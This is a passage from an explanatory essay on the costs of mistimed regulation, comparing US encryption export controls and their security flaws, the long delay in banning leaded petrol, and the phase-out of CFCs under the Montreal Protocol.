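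These percentages measure how many servers were exposed, not how many people were harmed. The DROWN researchers had no reason to think anyone had used the attack before the announcement. Repairs could also be quick. About a week after FREAK was announced, the share of trusted servers at risk had fallen from 36.7% to 6.5%. The only burden we can be sure of is the work of finding and fixing the flaws.

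Logjam still put online voters at risk during a 2015 state election in New South Wales. Their voting system, iVote, loaded code from an outside server that was vulnerable to the attack. One of the researchers examining iVote had helped to develop Logjam, which was not yet public. *The New South Wales iVote System* (2015) reports that the flaw would have allowed the researchers to attack any voter's session. They could not warn the public at the time because browser makers were still preparing fixes.

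The most alarming claims about Logjam have weaker support. Adrian and colleagues also argued that a government could break 1024-bit primes, and that breaking one would let it read traffic to 66% of a common type of virtual private network (VPN), which organisations use to connect their offices securely. Eyal Ronen and Adi Shamir, a co-inventor of RSA, disputed the paper's practical implications in *Critical Review of Imperfect Forward Secrecy*. Paul Wouters, a developer of VPN software, asked in *66% of VPN’s are not in fact broken* how the researchers could know which primes those servers used. Adrian and colleagues had scanned a sample of internet addresses to see which primes the servers supported and preferred, but had not observed real connections. They had also never broken a 1024-bit prime, and they called the formula behind their estimate inherently imprecise.

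The argument over VPNs has little bearing on how much harm the export controls did, because 1024-bit keys were not export-grade. The team did break 512-bit primes, which were export-grade, and carry out the attack. But the controls were only one cause of the attacks. Logjam also depended on a flaw in TLS, FREAK depended on bugs in browsers, and all three attacks depended on servers whose operators had left obsolete options on for years. Without the controls, though, the designers of SSL would have had much less reason to include deliberately weak modes.

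### What did the government gain?

Supporters of the controls said that the NSA had stopped criminals and terrorists because it could read their messages in time, and that strong encryption would make this much harder. They conceded that they could not stop everyone from getting strong encryption, but hoped to slow its spread. They pointed out that criminals used telephones, which were cheap and convenient, despite knowing that the police could tap them. Most criminals, they argued, would probably also use ordinary products with weak or recoverable encryption.

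This argument is stronger than it may look now. Most people use whatever security comes with their software, so a limit on mass-market products can affect many people who could easily find stronger encryption. An intelligence agency also doesn't need to read every message.

It is hard to say how much the controls helped, because an agency that reveals which messages it can read will soon lose access to them. Even the agency would struggle to measure the benefit, since it would have to know which of its targets would have used strong encryption without the controls. Careful targets could get strong encryption anyway, and many careless ones would not have encrypted their messages at all. The controls helped only with people who would have used strong encryption if it had come with their software but did not go looking for it. This group was probably small in the early 1990s and grew as companies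 built encryption into browsers and other common programs.

The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, weighed these interests in a May 1996 report. It recommended relaxing export controls gradually but not eliminating them, and advised the government to experiment with key escrow (the earlier name for key recovery) instead of promoting it aggressively. It also concluded that the public could debate the policy adequately without classified information. The council evidently thought that slowing the spread of encryption still had some value, but not enough to justify the existing limits.

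Weak encryption also helped people outside the US government. Someone broke a 40-bit key in 3.5 hours in 1997, and a foreign intelligence service or a well-equipped criminal could have done the same. The controls did not stop criminals inside the United States from using strong encryption. In September 1997 the FBI's director, Louis Freeh, asked Congress to require key recovery in products sold domestically, but the administration did not adopt this as its policy.

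### Was the timing wrong, or the target?

Encryption is an imperfect example of premature restriction, because governments already had good evidence of danger when the controls began. They had long known that enemies could use codes to hide their plans. For decades the controls also did little harm, because the main users of strong encryption were armies and spies. The harm grew when banks, shops and ordinary people needed encryption too.

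By then the controls had a problem that better timing could not have solved, which was that anyone can copy encryption because it is a set of mathematical instructions. A government can stop a machine tool or an AI chip at the border. The State Department refused to let the programmer Philip Karn export a diskette of code that had already appeared in a book. An older version of PGP, a 128-bit encryption program, was already on the internet in 1998, when the US company that owned PGP arranged for a Swiss company to rebuild the program from a published book. A Dutch firm sold the result under the same name.

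Foreign companies could also write their own products. A 1997 survey by Trusted Information Systems counted 656 foreign encryption products from 29 countries and 963 American ones. Until December 1998, the export-control agreement among the United States and its allies did not restrict mass-market encryption software, so American companies faced limits that their foreign competitors often did not.

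The government replied that many foreign products were little used and that some were weaker than their makers claimed. A June 1999 count by researchers at George Washington University gives this some support. They found more than 800 foreign products but could confirm strong encryption in only 167. Anyone determined to find a strong product could do so, but the count does not show that most people abroad were using one. The controls probably slowed the spread of strong encryption among ordinary users while doing little to keep it from the terrorists and drug cartels that the government most often mentioned.

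Timing mattered more for the security flaws. Web security was new in the mid-1990s, and its designers had to build in export-grade modes because the limits still applied. If the government had lifted the limits a few years earlier, FREAK and Logjam would probably have had no export-grade modes to exploit. Following the National Research Council's advice in 1996 might have saved companies some sales, but by then programmers had already started building the weak modes into the web.

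## What did the delay in banning leaded petrol cost?

Public health officials were asking about the dangers of leaded petrol before it went on sale in the United States. In 1925 the company that made the additive withdrew it for about a year, then resumed sales. American drivers could buy leaded petrol for another seventy years.

Lead was useful because it reduced knocking in petrol engines. In these engines, a spark lights the mixture of fuel and air, and the flame should spread smoothly through it. If the piston compresses the mixture too much, some of it explodes before the flame arrives, which drivers hear as knocking. Higher compression makes an engine more powerful and efficient, but knock wastes power and can damage the engine, so it limited how far engineers could raise compression. A fuel's octane rating measures its resistance to knock. On 9 December 1921, researchers at General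 Motors (GM) added tetraethyl lead to the fuel in a test engine, which immediately ran more quietly and powerfully, according to The Conversation's *A century of tragedy*. Less than a teaspoon per gallon was enough.

Lead also left deposits that could foul the engine, so refiners added ethylene dibromide, which helped carry the lead out through the exhaust. People then breathed the lead in or swallowed it in dust and food.

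Lead mimics calcium, which nerve cells use to send signals, and it disrupts the way a young child's brain forms connections. Very high doses can kill a child, and much lower ones reduce scores on intelligence tests. In adults, lead raises blood pressure. *Global burden of cardiovascular disease attributable to lead exposure*, a 2026 analysis, also lists inflammation and damage to the lining of blood vessels among the ways lead harms the heart and arteries.

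### The pause of 1925

GM began selling leaded petrol in February 1923 under the name Ethyl, which left out the word "lead". In 1922 a chemist at the US Public Health Service had predicted that lead dust would collect along busy roads, and the Surgeon General had asked the manufacturers about the danger. Thomas Midgley, who had led GM's research on the fuel, replied that the streets would probably stay almost free of lead, but admitted that nobody had done experiments to check.

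The first people harmed were the workers who made the lead additive. In October 1924, five men died and about 35 became seriously ill at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey. Some hallucinated. According to Kovarik's *The Ethyl conflict & the media*, hundreds of refinery workers were poisoned in all, and at least 17 died. New York City and several other governments banned leaded petrol.

In early May 1925 the Ethyl Corporation, which GM and Standard Oil had set up to sell the additive, suspended sales. On 20 May the Surgeon General held a conference in Washington. Many people feared that oil was running out, and an Ethyl executive called the additive an apparent "gift of God" because it allowed better engines that would make oil last longer. Public health experts from Harvard and Yale opposed the fuel. One of them, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson, had predicted that the poisoning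 would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed.

The conference lasted one day and left the decision to a committee of outside experts, who had about seven months to investigate. They examined 252 men, mostly drivers and garage workers, none of whom had been exposed to leaded petrol for more than about two years. In January 1926 the committee reported that it had found no good grounds for a ban. It also warned that wider and longer use might cause chronic disease that its study could not detect, and it urged the government to continue the research. Ethyl resumed sales that year, but the government did not continue the research. In 1959 another committee considered a request from Ethyl to put more lead in petrol. It regretted that nobody had done the follow-up studies but did not object to the increase.

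The 1925 committee did competent work on too narrow a question. It could tell whether two years of exposure had made grown men visibly ill, but it examined no children and could not tell what exposure throughout childhood would do. The biologists' moratorium of 1974 was about as short as the committee's investigation, but it ended with rules that NIH had to keep reviewing. When the pause on leaded petrol ended, nobody outside the industry was responsible for re-examining the health risks.

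### Kehoe's rule

Robert Kehoe, a young doctor whom GM had hired to investigate the poisonings, told the conference that the companies would stop selling leaded petrol if anyone could show that it was dangerous. Until then, he thought, they should not have to give up a useful product because of opinions about what might happen. The industry held this position for the next half-century. In the inequality *p* × *H* > *C*, Kehoe's rule requires *p* to be close to one before anyone compares the harm with the cost of preventing it.

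The rule might have done less damage if independent scientists had been looking for proof of harm. But until the 1960s, most research on lead came from Kehoe's laboratory at the University of Cincinnati, which GM, Ethyl and the chemical company DuPont funded. Kehoe was also Ethyl's medical director. Kovarik (2005), in *Ethyl*, describes how the industry financed scientists who supported it, and how those scientists came to control the standards for judging whether lead was harmful. The companies with the most to lose from evidence of harm therefore largely decided what evidence to collect. It was easy to mistake a lack of evidence of harm for evidence that lead was safe. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* identifies the same kind of error in the British government's response to mad cow disease.

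Kehoe found lead in everyone he tested, including villagers in Mexico who lived far from traffic. He concluded that some lead in the body was natural, that people excreted it about as fast as they absorbed it, and that it did no harm below about 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood. But the villagers ate from lead-glazed pottery, so their lead levels were a poor guide to what was natural.

Clair Patterson, a geochemist who had dated the Earth from lead in meteorites, showed that the people Kehoe had used for comparison were also polluted with lead. Patterson needed an exceptionally clean laboratory because lead from the air contaminated his samples. In 1965 he estimated that Americans carried about 100 times as much lead as people would naturally have, and ice from Greenland later confirmed that lead pollution had risen steeply with industry.

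The companies also claimed, falsely according to Kovarik, that they had no alternative to lead. GM's own researchers had found that blending alcohol into petrol prevented knock. Benzene, a by-product of making coke for steel mills, also prevented it, and refiners could raise octane by processing the oil differently. The American Oil Company sold an unleaded premium petrol in the eastern United States for most of the period. The alternatives were less convenient, since preventing knock took far more alcohol than lead. GM could also patent the use of tetraethyl lead, but anyone could sell alcohol.

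### The long phase-down

The US government began to limit lead in petrol in 1973, partly for health and partly because lead ruins catalytic converters, the devices that clean a car's exhaust. Ethyl challenged the limits in court. In 1976, when Kehoe's rule had lasted for fifty years, a federal appeals court upheld the limits and decided that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could act on a significant risk without first proving actual harm.

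EPA (1985) set out the limits up to 1986, and the ban on leaded petrol for road vehicles followed ten years later.

| Date | Limit on lead in US petrol |
|---|---|
| 1973 rule | An average of 0.5 grams per gallon across leaded and unleaded petrol, by 1980 for large refineries and 1982 for small ones |
| 1982 rule | 1.10 grams per gallon of leaded petrol |
| July 1985 | 0.50 grams per gallon of leaded petrol |
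| January 1986 | 0.10 grams per gallon of leaded petrol |
| 1996 | Banned for road vehicles |

The 1982 rule worked less well than the EPA had expected. Leaded petrol was cheaper at the pump, and a survey in 1983 found that about 15.5% of the vehicles that needed unleaded petrol were running on leaded. By 1985 the EPA expected refiners to use 67% more lead in 1988 than it had forecast in 1982, which is one reason it tightened the limit so sharply.

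Many poorer countries took much longer. Governments agreed at a world summit in 2002 to phase out leaded petrol, but Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped only in July 2021. Some small aircraft still use leaded fuel.

### How much harm did the lead do?

The best-known estimate of the harm comes from *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (McFarland, Hauer and Reuben, 2022). It put the total loss from lead among Americans alive in 2015 at 824 million IQ points, or 2.6 points each on average. The estimated loss was greatest for people born from 1966 to 1970, at an average of 5.9 points each.

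The researchers started with national surveys that measured lead in the blood of 11,616 young children between 1976 and 2016. No comparable surveys existed for earlier years, so they estimated blood lead back to 1940 from records of how much leaded petrol Americans used, which children's blood lead had closely followed from 1976 to 1993. They then applied a published estimate of how many IQ points children lose at each level of lead, and multiplied the loss by the number of people exposed.

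The total includes lead from paint, pipes and food as well as petrol, which others often overlook. For example, *Childhood Lead-Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At-Risk Housing Nationwide*, a 2026 paper, attributes all 824 million points to leaded petrol. Petrol accounted for about half of the lead in Americans' blood during the 1970s, according to the EPA analysis discussed below. The total leaves out people who had died by 2015 and everyone born before 1940.

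Its other weak point is the link between lead and IQ. This comes from a 2005 study by Bruce Lanphear and colleagues, which pooled data from seven groups of children. Ernhart, whose own data were in the pool, objected in *Effects of Lead on IQ in Children* (2006) that Lanphear's team had used the blood test taken closest to the IQ test because it gave the strongest association. The association might also partly reflect differences in parents' intelligence and home life that the study had not fully removed. Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues replied in *Lead and IQ in Children* (2006) that they had decided in advance to use whichever measure predicted IQ best, and that later studies supported the choice. Their reply answers the charge that they picked a result after the fact, but choosing the strongest of several associations still tends to give a high estimate. The 824 million could therefore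 be well above the true loss, but only a very large error would make that loss small.

The same group's work on mental illness is more speculative. McFarland, Reuben and Hauer (2025), in *Contribution of childhood lead exposure*, used similar methods and attributed 151 million extra mental disorders among Americans to lead. The number of people affected could be smaller, because one person can have several disorders. The estimate assumes that lead causes the mental illness associated with it, as HealthDay's *Study Looks at Impact of Children's Exposure to Lead* (2024) points out. *Association of Childhood Lead Exposure With Adult Personality Traits* provides some direct evidence for a link. It followed 579 New Zealand children for more than 30 years and found more symptoms of mental illness among those with more lead in their blood, but that is a small group from which to estimate the mental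 health of a whole country.

The largest figures come from Bjorn Larsen and Ernesto Sánchez-Triana, who estimated in 2023 that lead caused 5.5 million deaths from heart disease and stroke worldwide in 2019. MDedge's *Lead exposure still global health burden* gives the confidence interval as 2.3 million to 8.3 million. Larsen and Sánchez-Triana put the cost of those deaths and of children's lost IQ at $6 trillion, or 6.9% of the world's output. Only about $1.4 trillion of this is lost income from lower IQ, a figure the Center for Global Development also gives. Most of the rest is the value they placed on the lives lost.

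The Global Burden of Disease study, by contrast, attributed only about 850,000 deaths in 2019 to lead. According to WYSO (2023), this study counted deaths from high blood pressure, whereas Larsen and Sánchez-Triana think lead damages the heart mostly in other ways. The two estimates differ too much to treat either as settled.

Both numbers cover lead from every source, and by 2019 hardly any country still sold leaded petrol for cars, so neither number measures the cost of banning it late. Old exhaust must have caused some of the deaths, since lead stays in soil and bone for decades, but nobody has worked out how many. The American figures are a better guide to the cost of delay because a large share of the lead they cover came from petrol.

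### What did the phase-down cost?

Before it tightened the limit in 1985, EPA compared the costs and benefits. Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues (1985), in *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline*, used a computer model of the US refining industry to find the cheapest way to make the same amount of petrol with less lead. They then estimated how much the lower limit would save. These are their figures for 1986, the first full year of the 0.10-gram limit:

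| Effect in 1986 | Millions of 1983 dollars |
|---|---|
| Extra cost of refining | 608 |
| Savings on vehicle maintenance | 914 |
| Savings on children's medical care and special teaching | 600 |
| Less damage from other exhaust pollutants | 222 |
| Better fuel economy | 187 |
| Fewer deaths and illnesses from high blood pressure in men | 5,897 |

The net benefit was $7.2 billion with the blood-pressure figure in the last row and $1.3 billion without it. EPA did not rely on that figure when it set the limit, because the research behind it had only just appeared.

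The maintenance savings from cutting lead were alone larger than the added cost of refining. Leaded fuel corroded exhaust systems, fouled spark plugs and made drivers change their oil more often. On these figures, cutting lead would have been worthwhile even if lead had been harmless to people. Drivers had trouble seeing this because leaded petrol was cheaper at the pump and the repair bills came later.

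The estimate for children was also very cautious. It included about $900 of medical care and $2,600 of extra teaching for each child whose blood lead the rule would keep below 25 micrograms per decilitre. It left out any lasting loss of intelligence and any benefit to children already below that level. It therefore omitted most of the harm that McFarland and colleagues later estimated.

### Were engines and thin science good reasons to wait?

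Defenders of the delay can point out that lead did a great deal for the car. Even Rosner and Markowitz, historians who are very critical of the industry, wrote that ending knock "allowed for the development of the automobile essentially as we know it today" (quoted in Environmental History's *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead*). Lead was also a cheap way to raise octane, and high-octane fuel mattered to military aircraft in the Second World War.

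Engines needed octane, and lead was only one way to provide it. Some older engines also relied on lead to protect their valves, but GAO's *Air Pollution* (1986) reports that EPA put the necessary amount at only 0.04–0.07 grams per gallon, below the limit that took effect in 1986. When the US Army switched many kinds of vehicle to unleaded petrol in the mid-1970s, it detected no increase in valve trouble.

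However, the EPA figures apply to 1980s refineries, and refineries in the 1920s were much cruder. A permanent ban in 1925 would have made good petrol more expensive and probably held back engine design for some years. This argument against a ban became much weaker after about 1950, when refiners widely adopted catalytic reforming, which produces high-octane petrol without lead.

The scientific defence of the delay, that nobody could have known about the harm, has some merit. *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures*, a review of the evidence on low doses, finds no convincing evidence before 1979 that fairly low exposure to lead reduced children's IQ. The experts who objected in 1925 rightly feared slow poisoning from exhaust, but they had no measurements of the effect on IQ, which later proved to be the most important harm.

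Other evidence arrived much earlier. In 1943 two American doctors, Randolph Byers and Elizabeth Lord, reported that children who seemed to have recovered from lead poisoning went on to do badly at school. Patterson published his estimate in 1965. The science was thin partly because the government had ignored its own committee's advice to keep studying the question. In *A 'Gift of God'?*, Rosner and Markowitz trace the controversy over the fuel's health effects to the 1920s, half a century before most experts thought it had begun. According to the paper's abstract, officials and scientists came under pressure to play down the hazards.

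The decision to resume sales in 1926 is easier to defend than the failure to check what happened next. By the mid-1960s, refiners had a practical way to replace lead, and there was good reason to think the whole population was contaminated. EPA restricted lead in petrol in 1973, six years before the first convincing evidence that lead lowered IQ, so regulators could justify a restriction without that evidence.

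### What would ten years have saved?

Suppose the United States had begun its phase-down in 1963 instead of 1973, and lead levels had then fallen along the same path. Children born in 1966–70 would have had as much lead in their blood as those born in 1976–80 did, those born in 1971–75 as much as those born in 1981–85, and so on.

If each five-year group is about the same size, most of the terms cancel when the gains are added up. What remains is ten years of births at the peak level of harm, minus ten years of births at today's level. McFarland and colleagues give the figures for the peak:

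- 20.8 million people born in 1966–70 × 5.9 points = 123 million IQ points
- 20.3 million people born in 1971–75 × 5.7 points = 116 million IQ points

That makes a total gain of about 239 million IQ points. If children today still lose as much as one point each to lead, the gain falls to about 200 million. Petrol supplied about half of the lead, so an earlier phase-down would have saved roughly 100 million points. The number could be lower, because the first few micrograms of lead do the most damage and children would still have absorbed those from other sources. It could also be higher, because McFarland and colleagues regard petrol as the dominant source of lead from the 1940s to the late 1980s.

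Making petrol with little lead for ten more years would have added to refining costs. Americans used far more leaded petrol in the 1960s than in 1986, and each gallon contained more lead, so the annual cost would have been higher than EPA's figure for 1986. If it had been ten times that figure, which is probably an overestimate, the ten years would have cost about $61 billion in 1983 dollars, or roughly $600 for each IQ point saved.

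An IQ point is worth more than that. The average American wage in 1983 was about $15,000. If one point raises earnings by 1%, which is at the low end of economists' estimates, it adds $150 a year. Over a 40-year career, that is worth about $2,000 at birth, discounting future income at 3% a year. The 100 million points would then be worth about $200 billion, and the counterfactual cost of the ten-year delay would be about $140 billion in 1983 dollars.

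This figure is rough and depends heavily on the disputed link between lead and IQ. If the true loss of IQ was half as large, the delay still cost about $40 billion. Neither figure counts heart disease, mental illness, or the money drivers would have saved on repairs.

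## What did delay cost in the case of CFCs, and what did early action save?

Thomas Midgley, who led General Motors' research on leaded petrol, also led the team that developed CFCs (chlorofluorocarbons) as refrigerants in 1928. Refrigerators then ran on gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison people when they leaked. CFCs were neither poisonous nor flammable. Manufacturers later used them in air conditioners, insulating foam, cleaning fluids, spray cans and, according to the magazine Grist, hamburger wrappers.

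With CFCs, unlike leaded petrol, nobody suspected any harm until 1974. Within about five years, several governments restricted their use in spray cans. Most other uses went unrestricted until after 1987, so the case includes both early and late action.

### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. Most of it is in the stratosphere, roughly 10 to 50 kilometres up, where it absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages plants. CFCs destroy it in four steps:

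1. CFCs hardly react with anything in the lower air and do not wash out in rain, so they last long enough to drift up into the stratosphere.
2. Strong ultraviolet light there breaks the CFC molecule and frees a chlorine atom.
3. The chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
4. The resulting chlorine monoxide meets a loose oxygen atom and gives up its own: ClO + O → Cl + O₂.

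The chlorine atom can then start again at step 3 and destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules before another reaction binds it.

Antarctica loses far more ozone than anywhere else because of its weather. Each winter a ring of wind, the polar vortex, traps air cold enough for clouds to form in the stratosphere. Reactions on the cloud particles convert chlorine from harmless compounds into forms that attack ozone when sunlight returns in spring. The vortex was unusually large in 2026. NOAA (2026), the US agency that monitors the atmosphere, reports that the ozone hole that year was the seventh largest in 48 years, although there was less chlorine than in 2000.

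### The early action on spray cans

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published their warning in *Nature* in June 1974. They had worked out from the chemistry that CFCs should destroy ozone, but nobody had yet measured any loss.

Many North Americans stopped buying sprays that contained CFCs. The United States banned most of these sprays in 1978, and Canada, Sweden and the Netherlands also banned or discouraged them. World production of CFCs fell from about 910,000 tonnes in 1974 to 850,000 in 1979 (Velders et al., 2007, *The importance of the Montreal Protocol in protecting climate*).

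The ban on CFCs in sprays was based on theory, but it was not premature in the sense used here, because the danger was real and the cost was low. Manufacturers could replace the CFCs in hairspray with cheap hydrocarbons such as butane, or sell a pump or a roll-on instead. In the inequality *p* × *H* > *C*, the cost *C* was so small that even a modest probability of danger justified a ban. It made sense to begin with sprays because no good replacement for the CFCs in refrigerators was on sale.

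Consumers and the early bans also prevented the production of roughly 2–7 million tonnes of CFCs from 1975 to 1987. This estimate assumes that without the 1974 warning, production of all CFCs would have grown by 3–7% a year, the range that Velders and colleagues use for the two main CFCs. The range is cautious, because production of those two had grown by more than 10% a year since 1960. At 3–7% growth, the world would have made 15–20 million tonnes of CFCs over the period. It actually made about 12.5 million, a figure interpolated from the production data in their paper.

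### Why did the other uses wait?

The spray bans did not cover refrigerators, foam or solvents, and much of Europe and Asia kept using CFCs in sprays. By 1987 CFC production had risen to about 1.17 million tonnes, well above its 1974 level.

The delay in the United States was partly political. Works in Progress' *How we fixed the ozone layer* describes resistance from DuPont, the largest producer, and from the Reagan administration. Anne Gorsuch, who ran the EPA from 1981 to 1983, dismissed ozone depletion as another environmental scare.

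International talks also stalled. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted a worldwide ban on CFC sprays. The European Community preferred a cap on production capacity, which would have let its factories increase output because they had spare capacity. Each side had already adopted the policy it proposed. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed countries to cooperate on research but set no limits on CFCs.

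Regulators had some excuse for delay, because the best available science became less worrying between 1979 and 1984. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences predicted that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16% of the ozone layer. It lowered the estimate to 5–9% in 1982 and to 2–4% in 1984, as chemists measured the relevant reactions more accurately.

In May 1985, three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by about a third since the early 1970s. The forecasts had missed this because the models left out reactions on cloud particles. The European Environment Agency notes that the discovery came by luck from research with another purpose, and calls this "hardly a reassuring reflection on the status of deliberate monitoring". It also argues that regulators could have been more cautious from the start. Nobody could have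 foreseen the ozone hole, but chemists knew that CFCs were artificial, long-lasting and certain to spread around the world, so any problem would take many years to go away.

### The Montreal Protocol and its adjustments

In September 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their CFC production by 1999, according to the Lawrence Hall of Science's *OZ9. Global Efforts to Recover Ozone*. Scientists did not yet agree on what had caused the ozone hole, and the research flights that found the decisive evidence of chlorine were still under way that month.

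A 50% cut would not have saved the ozone layer. The treaty succeeded largely because it included a procedure for changing its own limits:

1. At least every four years, panels of experts review the science, the environmental effects, and the cost and availability of alternatives.
2. The member countries meet and decide whether to adjust the limits. They try to reach consensus, but a two-thirds majority can decide if they fail. Since 1990 that majority has had to include most of the developing countries voting and most of the others.
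3. The new limit binds every member about six months after formal notice, without each country having to ratify it.

This fast procedure applies only to chemicals the treaty already covers. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

The protocol's members used the procedure almost immediately. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC production in industrial countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996, with small exceptions for uses such as asthma inhalers. Developing countries had until 2010, and richer countries paid into a fund to help them switch. Members tightened their limits about as quickly as NIH had loosened its rules on recombinant DNA, although they needed agreement among dozens of governments.

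Harry Slaper, Guus Velders and colleagues estimated in *Nature* in 1996 how these changes would affect skin cancer rates. With no restrictions, rates in the United States and north-western Europe could have quadrupled by 2100. Under the original 1987 limits, they could still have doubled. Under the 1992 limits, the increase would peak at just under 10%, around 2060. Because governments could revise the treaty, they avoided most of the increase projected under its original limits.

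### What would have happened without any controls?

In *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009) simulated a "world avoided", in which nobody ever regulated the chemicals that destroy ozone. They assumed that production of these chemicals would grow by 3% a year. Their model calculated sunlight, chemistry and air movements together, so a loss of ozone could change temperatures and winds, which could then cause further losses.

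In their simulation, the world loses 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. The Antarctic hole lasts all year. Ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics holds steady until about 2053, then falls almost to zero within five years, because the air has become cold enough for the reactions that cause the Antarctic hole. By 2060, the ultraviolet light that causes sunburn more than doubles in the northern mid-latitudes in summer.

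CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases. In a 2007 study, Velders and colleagues compared the actual world with one without the Montreal Protocol and one without either the protocol or the 1974 warning. Their figures for 2010 are therefore projections.

| Scenario | Emissions in 2010 (billion tonnes of CO₂ equivalent) | Warming effect in 2010 (watts per square metre) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual controls | 1.4 | 0.32 |
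| No Montreal Protocol | 15–18 | 0.60–0.65 |
| No 1974 warning and no later controls | 24–76 | 0.8–1.6 |
| Carbon dioxide, for comparison | 29–35 | 1.8 |

Two effects offset part of the Montreal Protocol's climate benefit: ozone loss itself cools the planet slightly, and some CFC substitutes are greenhouse gases. Even after subtracting these effects, the protocol cut emissions by 10–12 billion tonnes a year, five or six times the reduction that the Kyoto Protocol on climate change aimed for in its first period. It also protected plants. According to Mongabay's *In saving the ozone layer we avoided even more intense global warming* (2021), a study in *Nature* found that without it, stronger ultraviolet light would have damaged plants so much that plants and soil would have stored up to 690 billion tonnes less carbon by the end of this century, which could have added as much as 1°C of warming.

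Estimates of the skin cancers avoided vary with the period they cover. A Dutch-led team calculated in 2013 that the Montreal Protocol would prevent about two million cases a year worldwide by 2030. The EPA estimates that 443 million cases and 2.3 million deaths will be avoided among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. The EPA's figures are so large mainly because they cover two centuries of births, including people who will live when the ozone layer would have been almost gone without regulation.

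These numbers measure the harm from never acting, which was unlikely. The simulations assume that producers keep expanding for decades while the ozone layer visibly disappears. Someone would have noticed the Antarctic hole even without Molina and Rowland, and governments would probably have restricted CFCs eventually. The scenario without the 1974 warning is especially uncertain, because production would nearly triple in 35 years at 3% annual growth but rise more than tenfold at 7%. Velders and colleagues urge caution with it. Still, without Molina and Rowland's theory, scientists in 1985 would have had no obvious explanation for the hole, and they might have lost several more years finding one.

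### What did the actual delay cost?

The delay did much less damage than never acting would have. The ozone layer thinned by about 5–6% at middle latitudes, where most people in rich countries live, according to NASA Earth Observatory. In the simulation of a world without restrictions, the global loss was 67%.

The most useful comparison is with a phase-out starting in 1977, ten years before the Montreal Protocol, which Minh Ha-Duong and colleagues examined in *A pro-active stratospheric ozone protection scenario*. They found that stratospheric chlorine would have stayed below the level at which scientists discovered the ozone hole, even if countries had kept using a significant amount of CFCs permanently. After reviewing the uses sector by sector, they concluded that the extra cost of starting early would have been moderate.

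The ten-year delay added about 10 million tonnes of CFCs, assuming that production would otherwise have fallen from 1977 much as it did after 1987. That is more than the early action on sprays had prevented by 1987. Some CFCs stay in the air for about a century, so the extra production causes harm long after the delay ended. In their 2022 assessment, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The full 2026 assessment is due at the end of the year.

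Recovery could take longer than that. The protocol exempts chemicals that factories use up as raw materials, or feedstocks, because negotiators expected almost none to escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) find that about 3.6% of feedstock production leaks into the air, compared with 0.5% in their reference case. If that continues, the ozone layer at middle latitudes could recover seven years later.

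By a rough calculation, the delay would cause about 240,000 deaths from skin cancer. Slaper and colleagues estimated that skin cancer would increase by just under 10% at its peak, but that includes harm from CFCs already released by 1977. The calculation assumes that the delay caused half of the increase, or 5% at the peak and 2.5% on average over 80 years. Skin cancer now kills about 120,000 people a year worldwide, and 120,000 × 0.025 × 80 = 240,000. This may be too high, because Slaper's team studied mostly light-skinned populations, who are more vulnerable. It also leaves out cataracts, crop damage and the warming from the extra CFCs.

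A 1997 study for the Canadian government estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost $235 billion between 1987 and 2060. At $1 million per life, far less than US agencies use, 240,000 deaths would cost about the same, before discounting for the deaths, many of them, that lie in the future. Starting ten years earlier would have added only part of the $235 billion. Restriction of the other uses of CFCs therefore probably counts as delayed, but this depends on how much it would have cost to do without CFCs in the late 1970s.

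### Forecast costs and DuPont's change of mind

Producers and users of CFCs expected a phase-out to be very expensive. In the late 1980s, industry groups pointed out that Americans owned about $135 billion of equipment that relied on CFCs. That figure was a poor guide to the cost because the Montreal Protocol restricted the production of new CFCs but let owners keep their existing equipment. They could run it on recycled or stockpiled CFCs, or convert it to use substitutes.

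More careful forecasts were also too high. In 1988 the EPA estimated that halving the use of CFCs would cost about $3.55 per kilogram. By 1993 the estimate had fallen to $2.45, even though the goal was now a complete phase-out by 1996. Carmakers predicted in 1993 that air conditioning without CFCs would add $650–1,200 to the price of a car, but by 1997 the actual figure was $40–400. The Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank that often supports regulation, publicised both comparisons and may have picked striking examples, but the size of the carmakers' error is hard to explain by selection alone.

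Forecasters were wrong largely because they assumed users would replace each kilogram of CFCs with a kilogram of a more expensive chemical. Velders and colleagues estimate that users eliminated about 80% of the demand for ozone-depleting chemicals without turning to other fluorocarbons, the chemical family that includes the closest substitutes. Some used unrelated chemicals, and others changed their manufacturing, wasted less or did without. Electronics companies, for example, had used a CFC to clean circuit boards. Many found they could clean the boards with water or solder them in a way that required no cleaning, and some saved money.

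DuPont's position on CFCs changed with its commercial prospects. In 1975 it promised in newspaper advertisements to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by depleting ozone. Robert Kehoe had made a similar promise about leaded petrol fifty years earlier. DuPont looked for substitutes in the late 1970s but largely gave up around 1980, when new rules seemed unlikely. In 1986 it publicly supported international limits and said that it could produce substitutes in about five years if there was a market for them.

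In early March 1988, DuPont's chairman told three senators that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts in CFCs. Later that month, an international panel reported that ozone had declined over the populated northern hemisphere as well as Antarctica. Within days, DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs.

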